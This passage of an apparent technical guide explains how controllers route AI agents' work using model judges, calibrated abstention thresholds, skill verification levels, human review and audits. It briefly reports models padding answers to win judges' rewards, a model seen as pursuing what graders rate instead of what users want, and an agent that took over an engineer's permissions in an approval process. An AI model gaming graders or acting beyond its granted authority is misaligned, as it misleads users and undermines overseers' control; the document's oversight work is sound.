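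A forecast based on the judges' average error rates put this gain at 10 points, but it was actually 4.8. Judges tended to be wrong on particular questions, which an average doesn't show. A forecast using the verdicts on each question in a small labelled sample was 4.6 points.

Votes also use money that could pay for more attempts. When a verdict cost as much as an attempt, always asking for nine verdicts did worse than always asking for one, even on GPQA. On that benchmark, nine verdicts fell 3.8 points short of the best way to spend the same budget, and one fell 2.6 points short.

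Weaver, a more elaborate panel that combines many weak verifiers into one score, also fails to transfer. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score solved 86–93% of MATH-500, compared with about 81% when the judges chose. On GPQA, it solved only about 43%, less than using a single judge's verdict.

Panels of model judges may be better suited to grading individual rubric criteria than whole answers. On RuVerBench, the mistakes of three leading judges overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. Different models could therefore correct one another's mistakes, although Peng and colleagues tested repeated votes by one judge, not a mixed panel. Before paying for a panel, a developer can collect a sample of wrong work and count how much of it most of the judges accept.

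### What training against a judge reveals

When a model learns from a judge's verdicts, it produces thousands of answers and shifts towards whatever the judge rewards. This exposes faults in the judge that would not show up in a few dozen verdicts.

The choice of judge matters even when the rubric stays the same. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with five different judges. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised the score about as much as training with the worst judge did. The model trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge was better at communication and emergency referrals, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini was better at hedging and complex responses.

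Most of the judges also rewarded length. Training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge raised the share of the model's answers that reached a 4,000-character limit from 4% to 97%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, an explicit length penalty more than halved the average answer's length and slightly raised its score. A controller that retries until a judge approves may push its agent towards padding in the same way, so it makes sense to combine the judge with a gate that limits length.

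Liu and colleagues then combined judges in pairs. Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a score of 0.307, between the two judges' individual scores. The score rose to 0.347, higher than either judge's alone, when they left out the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most. The cutoff was a gap of 1.2 points between the two ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

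The best version also weighted each judge by its confidence. A judge model assigns a probability to every possible rating before it outputs one, and its confidence is 1/(1 + the variance of those probabilities). Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4, while another splits it evenly between 1 and 5. The second judge's average is 3, its variance is 4 and its confidence is 0.2, so the combined rating is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.2)/1.2, or about 3.8, instead of the plain average of 3.5. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, weighting alone gave 0.330, slightly below the better judge's score. Weighting and leaving out disagreements together gave 0.364.

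These gains may be fragile. A slightly looser cutoff for disagreement scored worse than no cutoff, and two other ways of measuring confidence left the model worse than before training. On GPQA, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

For routing, the useful result is that averaging judges' verdicts discards the information in their disagreement. A training program can ignore an answer on which judges disagree, but a controller still has to act, either by looking for more evidence on the disputed criterion or by showing both verdicts to a person. Liu and colleagues warn that one judge may be right about a safety problem that the others miss, which is another reason not to decide safety criteria by majority vote.

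A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the model adapts to it. When Motwani and colleagues trained a story-writing model on a fixed rubric, its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. In another test, they trained models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. Results on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but the stories' overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

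They solved this with a curriculum that adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. With this curriculum and comparisons instead of scores, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators made 500 comparisons each, and they preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

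A controller's agent doesn't learn from each rejection in this way, but it may already be good at producing work that judges approve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is a good reason for people to regularly inspect work that the judge has passed.

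### Whether judging is easier than producing

Hopes for model judges rest largely on the idea that recognizing good work is easier than producing it. Motwani and colleagues argue that a writer has to search an enormous space of possible stories, while a judge only has to compare the few it is given. They define a model as having a gap between the two abilities if the answer it picks from N of its own attempts is better, on average, than a single attempt.

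This gap appeared in creative writing. A small model wrote several stories, compared every pair and picked the one with the most wins. The chosen story beat a single attempt more than half the time even with only two stories to choose from, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model. The weakness of this test is that GPT-5.2 judged the results, and it may favor the same kinds of stories as the small model. People also preferred the trained model's stories, which is stronger evidence because the only judge in training was a frozen copy of the model itself.

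The results on research proposals suggest the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal in TASTE, and in each pair an expert scored one at least two points above the other. The model did no better than chance at identifying the higher-scored proposal, so having it write ten proposals and pick the best would probably gain little.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with papers from four research communities. The agents matched the human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A judge that responds to good presentation would overrate these proposals.

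On average, the judges in Iyengar's data accepted 93% of correct MATH-500 answers but also 51% of wrong ones. A capable model's mistakes are hard for both judges and software tests to catch, even though checking a solution may be easier than finding one.

Even where the gap exists, it can be more useful for training than for routing. A judge that picks the better of two answers 60% of the time beats chance, and training can build on that advantage over thousands of examples. But a controller has to decide whether to accept one piece of work, and a verdict that is wrong 40% of the time is a weak basis for that decision.

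### What authority a judge's verdict should have

Judges and gates can be compared by the odds rule, under which a pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by τ/f. This factor was 9.5 for the test suite in the earlier examples. The table's two RuVerBench figures are based on the assumption that the judge errs equally often on met and unmet criteria. For the pairs of proposals, the figure is the odds that the chosen proposal is the better one.

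| Question for the judge | Judge | A favourable verdict multiplies the odds by | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a research report meet a clear criterion? | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 18 | Binding |
| Does a coding log meet a clear criterion? | GPT-5.4 | About 8 | Binding if the judge cites evidence that a program can find |
| Is this mathematical answer correct? | A random one of eight older judges | 1.8 | Advisory |
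| Which research proposal is better? | Fable 5 | 1.5 | Advisory, with a person deciding |

A model judge's verdict on a clear criterion can be as informative as a decent test suite, but its opinion of a whole answer may be worth very little. The developer should write down what a good answer needs, use a program to check every criterion it can, and ask the judge about the rest one at a time. The judge should be allowed to return "indeterminate" when the evidence doesn't settle a criterion.

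These figures come from particular judges and tasks, and agents may differ in how convincing their mistakes are. A new judge's verdicts should therefore not affect decisions at first. For a few weeks, the controller can record the judge's verdicts while people decide, then compare the two on each criterion. Spotify skipped this step and later found its judge too rigid.

After the trial, the developer can decide separately for each criterion whether the judge may reject work and whether it may accept work. If people confirm nearly all of the judge's rejections on a criterion, the controller can return rejected work for revision automatically, even if the judge's passes are unreliable. A wrong rejection causes one extra revision, as long as work that reaches the retry limit goes to a person instead of being discarded, but a wrong pass may reach the user. Letting a judge accept work on its own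 therefore requires much stronger evidence, and for payments, deletions or medical advice it should also require a gate or a person.

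## Abstaining and handing decisions to people

Work that passes its checks may still be wrong. The controller can accept that risk or pay a person to review the work. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) addresses the general form of this choice, deriving the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input.

### When to act without review

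Let q be the probability that the work is right, given everything the controller knows. Let E be the cost of accepting wrong work, and R the cost of a review that always reaches the right decision. Accepting costs (1 − q)E on average, and a review costs R whether the work is right or wrong. The controller should therefore accept when (1 − q)E is no more than R, which rearranges to

q ≥ 1 − R/E

If a wrong acceptance costs 100 and a review costs 5, the threshold for accepting work without review is a 0.95 probability that it is correct. In the earlier examples, that probability was 0.93 when the better agent's work passed the test suite. Accepting the work would cost almost 7 on average, which is more than a review, so it should go to a person.

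The earlier threshold for making another attempt, C/(B + C), is the same rule. An abstention is worse than a correct result by the lost benefit B, and a wrong result is worse by B + C.

The controller doesn't need an exact value of q. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 0.2 for refusing and 1 for an error. Once the probability of a correct answer is known to exceed 0.8, the decision is the same whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

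Better information about q can still save a lot of reviewing. Out of 1,000 tasks, 610 of the better agent's patches passed, and 40 of those were wrong. Accepting them all costs 4,000, and reviewing them all costs 3,050. Suppose a judge's confidence could split them into 400 patches with four wrong ones and 210 with 36 wrong ones. Accepting the first group and reviewing the second would cost 1,450.

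*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities it uses contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. A controller could similarly use a separate threshold for each kind of task.

### Setting the threshold from human-labelled cases

A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for q. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better of two answers from chat assistants. On average, its confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points. They therefore set the threshold from data:

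1. People label about 500 pairs of answers.
2. The judge chooses an answer in each pair and gives its confidence. To make the confidence more realistic, the judge answers five times, each time after seeing different examples of human preferences, and the system averages the probabilities. This reduced the gap from 22 points to about 10.
3. Starting from a very strict threshold, a program calculates how high the true rate of disagreement with people could plausibly be among the verdicts above it.
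4. The program lowers the threshold step by step and stops before this upper limit exceeds the rate the developer will tolerate.

Suppose the developer will tolerate disagreement with people on 10% of accepted pairs. At one threshold, the judge accepts 200 of the labelled pairs and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. The upper limit is about 9%, so the program allows this threshold. At a more lenient threshold, the judge accepts 300 pairs and disagrees on 25, or 8.3%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the program keeps the stricter threshold.

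In the experiments, the procedure has at least a 90% chance of choosing a threshold at which accepted verdicts agree with people at the target rate or better. The remaining 10% allows for an unlucky sample of labelled pairs. The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

Jung and colleagues used the procedure in a cascade of three judges, each with its own threshold. If the most expensive judge's confidence is also below its threshold, the cascade abstains. The table gives averages over 1,000 random splits of the data into labelled and test cases.

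| | Summaries, 90% target | Chat answers, 85% target |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the cascade decided | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Share of those decided by GPT-4 Turbo | 43.5% | 17.5% |
| Runs that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Runs that met the target with GPT-4 Turbo alone and no safety margin | 47.5% | 54.4% |

The last row uses the most lenient threshold that met the target on the labelled cases. It failed about half the time, as one would expect of a threshold with no allowance for chance.

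A later test in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) was less successful. It used newer judges, an 85% target and a confidence measure trained for the purpose. The cascade met the target in 94.8% and 92.7% of runs on two datasets, but in 79.2% and 51.6% on two others. The labelled and test cases were random splits of the same data, so a change in the cases can't explain the misses, though chance variation in the test sets may explain some. A developer should check the threshold on another set of labelled cases before relying on it.

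*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a simpler calculation. With a 10% limit, each accepted verdict that agrees with people adds 0.1 to a total, and each one that disagrees subtracts 0.9. *SCOPE* picks the most lenient threshold at which the total is at least 1, so 100 accepted verdicts can include up to nine disagreements. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and *SCOPE* averages the two probabilities. If the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 70%, and the controller will probably abstain.

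Across four judges and three datasets, 9.7–9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong. The share of cases accepted ranged from 25% for the smallest judge on one dataset to 98% for a larger judge on another. This guarantee is weaker than the one in *Trust or Escalate*, because it limits the error rate to 10% only on average over many possible samples of labelled cases. The threshold set from any one sample may produce a higher error rate.

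Both guarantees concern agreement with people, so if the people who label the cases share a mistake, the accepted verdicts can repeat it without breaking either guarantee.

### Choosing among many answers and accepting whole runs

A judge's confidence becomes less useful when the judge chooses among many candidates. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement with people. For one judge of summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with 20. If confidence were unrelated to agreement with people, it would happen about half the time.

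The remedy has two stages. The judge first makes a shortlist that is very likely to contain the answer people prefer, then picks one from it or abstains. If the shortlist contains the preferred answer 95% of the time and the pick from it is right 95% of the time, accepted choices agree with people about 90% of the time. In both stages, the stricter threshold gave lower agreement in at most 8% of comparisons.

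An agent's final answer can also look fine when an earlier step went wrong. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) therefore calibrates the decision on the whole run. Each step gets a risk score, and the run's score is one minus the product of the steps' chances of being sound. If a search has a risk of 0.20, a tool call 0.10 and the final answer 0.05, the run's score is 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.32, compared with 0.05 for the final answer alone.

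Developers should check which error rate such a method limits. Opoku and Banahene limit the share of all runs that are both accepted and wrong. A controller that accepts half of all runs can therefore meet a 10% target even if 20% of the runs it accepts are wrong. Jung and Badshah and their colleagues limit the error rate among accepted cases, which is the rate that matters to people who use the accepted work.

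### How much work has to go to people

A developer can estimate the smallest possible amount of abstention before building anything. Suppose an agent is wrong 40% of the time and accepted work may be wrong at most 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, a perfect check would accept all 600 correct ones. It could add only 67 wrong ones before reaching the limit, so it would still have to withhold 333. In general, if μ is the agent's error rate and α is the limit, the controller must abstain on at least

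(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its cases. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this formula as a first test of whether a target is realistic. For an agent that is wrong 80% of the time, the minimum is 78%, and better confidence scores cannot lower it. Only a better agent, an easier set of tasks or a looser limit can.

Real controllers withhold more than the minimum because they also withhold correct work. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), one abstention method referred an average of 100.5 questions per model for review. The model's ordinary answer was wrong on 31.3% of them, so a reviewer would have found nothing to correct in about two-thirds of cases. Referring this many questions can still be worthwhile. With E at 100 and R at 5, a referral is justified whenever the chance of an error is above 5%.

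The total can still be too much for the people available. Jung and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a million pairs of answers, far too many for people to judge. A cascade that decided 55.7% of them would leave 443,000 for people, which would take more than 7,000 hours at one minute each.

### When the cases change

A threshold can fail when the controller handles cases unlike the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by taking the labelled pairs and the test pairs from different sets of chat models. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs.

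Kotte tested larger changes, such as setting a threshold on news articles for a model that picks out names, then applying that threshold to online posts. The error rate of accepted work exceeded a 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. The models' average error on the new data was between 40% and 84%, so even a perfect check would have had to withhold between a third and four fifths of the cases to meet the limit.

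Adjusting the threshold after each accepted case didn't help, and 14 of the 16 transfers still failed. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary change if it gets feedback on correctness only for work it has accepted, because the first cases accepted after a change may all be wrong and that feedback comes too late. A monitor that also got feedback on withheld cases stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers by abstaining whenever it couldn't establish that accepting was safe. On easier data, it accepted 65–97% of cases.

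Human review can supply this information. When the controller hands over a case, it should keep the answer it withheld and ask the reviewer to record whether that answer was right. The controller can then test a more lenient threshold on past cases before using it.

The agent itself may also change. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested a medical model that kept learning while it answered questions. In 20 runs at each of three error limits, the error rate on accepted answers never exceeded the limit. At the two stricter limits, 20% and 25%, the model was wrong too often, and the method correctly withheld its answers. Five methods without this kind of guarantee exceeded those two limits in every run.

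Correcting a judge's confidence for a new task requires some labels from that task. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compares two standard corrections. Temperature scaling makes all of a judge's probabilities more or less extreme, for example turning 0.9 into 0.75. Platt scaling can also shift them all up or down. The table shows how often each correction made the judge's probabilities worse on the new task.

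| | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

Sixteen labels helped both methods, but choosing the simpler correction mattered almost as much. Most of the judges were small, and each task had only 40 cases. Better probabilities didn't always lead to better decisions. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Platt scaling cut the share of cases accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average cost of a decision from 0.51 to 0.73. A developer who corrects the confidence scores therefore has to choose a new threshold.

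A new agent, like a new task, can make an existing calibration unreliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that reusing one judge's calibration across different models can badly distort estimates of the models' accuracy, and distorts comparisons between them even more.

### Routing by stakes

Chow's rule allows the threshold to vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of refusing varies by input. For a controller, the cost of a mistake usually varies far more than the cost of a review. The table keeps R at 5 and uses illustrative costs.

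| Action | Cost if wrong | Threshold for acting without review |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft that a person will edit | 10 | 0.50 |
| Change a web page that the controller can restore | 100 | 0.95 |
| Send an email to every customer | 1,000 | 0.995 |
| Delete the only copy of a database | 10,000 | 0.9995 |

When an action goes wrong and the controller can undo it, the loss is limited to the repair and any harm that occurs before someone notices. The loss from an irreversible action has no such limit. The accuracy required for an irreversible action may also be higher than a developer can establish from data. To be 95% confident that a gate's passes are right at least 99.95% of the time, the developer would need about 6,000 passes in a row without an error. A simple default is to send irreversible actions to a person unless there is specific evidence that they are safe.

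*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) builds this default into the software that runs an agent's skills. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a procedure. Each skill comes with a list of what it may do, such as deleting files under a certain path or making payments, and an operator assigns it a verification level before the agent starts.

- If a skill is **unverified**, a person must approve every irreversible action the agent takes while using it, including actions on the skill's own list.
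- If a skill is **declared**, a trusted signer has examined it and vouched for the list. Irreversible actions on the list go ahead without a prompt, and other irreversible actions still go to a person.
- If a skill is **tested**, it has also passed trials with agents that try to cause damage. The software keeps comparing its log of approved actions with what actually changed, and ends the session if they don't match.

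Metere also defines a fourth level for skills with a formal proof, but describes it as an aspiration for now.

Suppose an operator has verified a skill for sending invoices by email. The agent can use it to send an invoice without asking, but it hands refund decisions to a person because nobody verified the skill for payments. The agent can't edit the skill during a session, because it could then add payments to the skill's verified uses itself.

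Reversible actions don't need approval at any level. The software holds each change in memory and either commits it or rolls it back. It counts an action as reversible only if it can restore the earlier state without anyone's help, so an email is irreversible even if the recipient agrees to ignore it.

The exemption is only as reliable as the verification behind it. At the declared level, it depends on one signer's judgement. At the tested level, the check compares the kind of action and its target but not the content, so an approved write to the correct file would pass even if the text were wrong.

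Permissions can also outlast the reason for granting them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures between people and agents. In 44 of them, an agent continued to use authority after the original conditions had changed. In one case, an agent took over an engineer's permissions and place in an approval process. The process required a second person, but it counted someone who was no longer making the decision. An exemption should therefore expire when the task ends, and the controller should check that an approval came from a person, not from an agent using that person's account.

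### What a handover should contain

A person can decide faster if the controller states exactly what it needs. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has an agent declare that it is abstaining and give a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. The reason helps determine where to send the case. A policy conflict needs someone who can interpret the policy, while a stronger model with better search might resolve a lack of evidence.

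Many cases don't need a full review. In one of the protocol's examples, a customer with two active orders asks to cancel one without saying which. The agent sends a short question with fixed options and continues when it has the answer. The question can include a default in case nobody replies in time, which is reasonable when the default is harmless, such as leaving both orders active. For irreversible actions, Metere's software treats silence as a refusal.

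A handover from one person to another lists the status of each task, the next action, anything blocking it and the policies that apply. A controller's handover to a person should also include the failed check and its evidence.

The protocol also uses the abstention rate to measure how well the system is working. A sudden rise in cases without enough evidence may mean that a search tool has broken. Repairing the tool would remove those cases from the queue, whereas adding reviewers would only clear them faster.

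### How reliable the reviewers are

Chow's threshold assumes that a review always reaches the right decision. If the reviewer is right with probability h, a review costs R plus an average of (1 − h)E for the reviewer's own mistakes. The controller should then accept when

q ≥ h − R/E

In the *DeepFact* study, specialists were right on 60.8% of test claims at first and on 90.9% after three rounds with an agent's evidence. With E at 100 and R at 5, these rates mean sending an output to review only if its probability of being correct is below about 0.56 or 0.86, respectively. An output that passes the gate with a 0.93 probability of being correct should go to a perfect reviewer, but not to a reviewer with either of these accuracy rates. If the stakes are high and the reviewer is no better than the gate, replacing the gate's verdict with the reviewer's gains nothing, so it makes more sense to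 require both to approve.

A reviewer's reliability can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) models this reliability as depending on both the time and the case. Its rule ignores the cost of review, so the system defers exactly when the person is currently at least as likely to be right as the model. Suppose a reviewer is right 97% of the time in the morning and 90% late in a long shift. Under this rule, a case the model has a 93% chance of getting right should go to the reviewer in the morning but not late in the shift.

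People also disagree with each other, and more often on the cases a controller hands over. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each pair of chat answers. An average of 90.2% of labels matched the majority on pairs the cascade decided, compared with 81.5% on pairs it withheld. The judge tended to be less confident where people disagreed more, so a single reviewer is less dependable on these cases. Experienced reviewers disagree about real work too. Maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged, and safety researchers agreed on an estimated 77% of even the clearest pairs of proposals. For important decisions, the controller can ask two people separately and call for discussion if they disagree.

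### Overload and approval by habit

Metere argues that if people have to approve every irreversible action, they will start approving everything without looking. This is plausible, but Metere doesn't measure it.

A developer would not see the problem from the logs alone. If 95% of the work in a queue is right, a reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 95% of the time. To tell this reviewer from a careful one, the developer can mix in work that is known to be wrong and count how much of it the reviewer rejects. The controller has to stop any test items the reviewer approves from taking effect. The developer can also use the result to update the estimate of the reviewer's reliability in the threshold.

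Reducing false alarms should help too, because reviewers have little reason to look closely when nearly every flag is wrong, as in Nguyen and Tran's case study.

Agents can also produce work faster than people can review it. Suppose agents hand over 90 cases a day and the reviewers can handle 50. After 20 working days, 800 cases are waiting, which is 16 days of work for the reviewers. Approving cases faster would shorten the queue but defeat the purpose of the review.

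The controller can instead review the cases with the highest expected loss, (1 − q)E. A payment with a 99% chance of being right and a loss of 10,000 if wrong has an expected loss of 100. A patch with a 70% chance of being right and a loss of 100 if wrong has an expected loss of 30. The payment should come first, although it is more likely to be right. Reviewing cases in this order amounts to raising R in Chow's rule until the reviews fit the available hours, because time spent on one case can't be spent on another.

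For cases below the cutoff, the controller can take reversible actions and hold irreversible ones. If too many irreversible actions are waiting, the agents should start fewer tasks.

### Auditing accepted work

People who see only the work that the controller hands over never find the errors it accepts. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, shows how many errors this can leave. Two model judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, graded 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers, without seeing either verdict, labelled those 252 and a random 252 of the 2,748 on which the judges agreed.

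Each response in the second group stands for about 11 others, so the calculation gives it 11 times the weight. With this weighting, DeepSeek agreed with the researcher on 91.4% of all responses. On the disputed ones, the researcher sided with DeepSeek about three times in five. These figures imply that DeepSeek was wrong on roughly 260 responses, only about 100 of which were disputed. A controller that sent only disagreements to a person would have missed more than half of DeepSeek's errors.

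A controller should therefore send a random sample of accepted work to reviewers, without telling them that it was accepted. If 59 randomly chosen pieces contain no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted pieces are wrong. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong takes 299 pieces with no errors. The developer can sample high-stakes work more heavily, as long as the calculation weights each piece to correct for the uneven sampling.

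Audits can also keep a running upper bound on the error rate. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the share of recent cases that were both accepted and wrong, then divides it by a lower bound on the share accepted. If the first is 4% and the second is 50%, at most 8% of accepted work is wrong. The result remains valid however often the controller checks it, so the controller can send more work to people as soon as the bound rises above the target.
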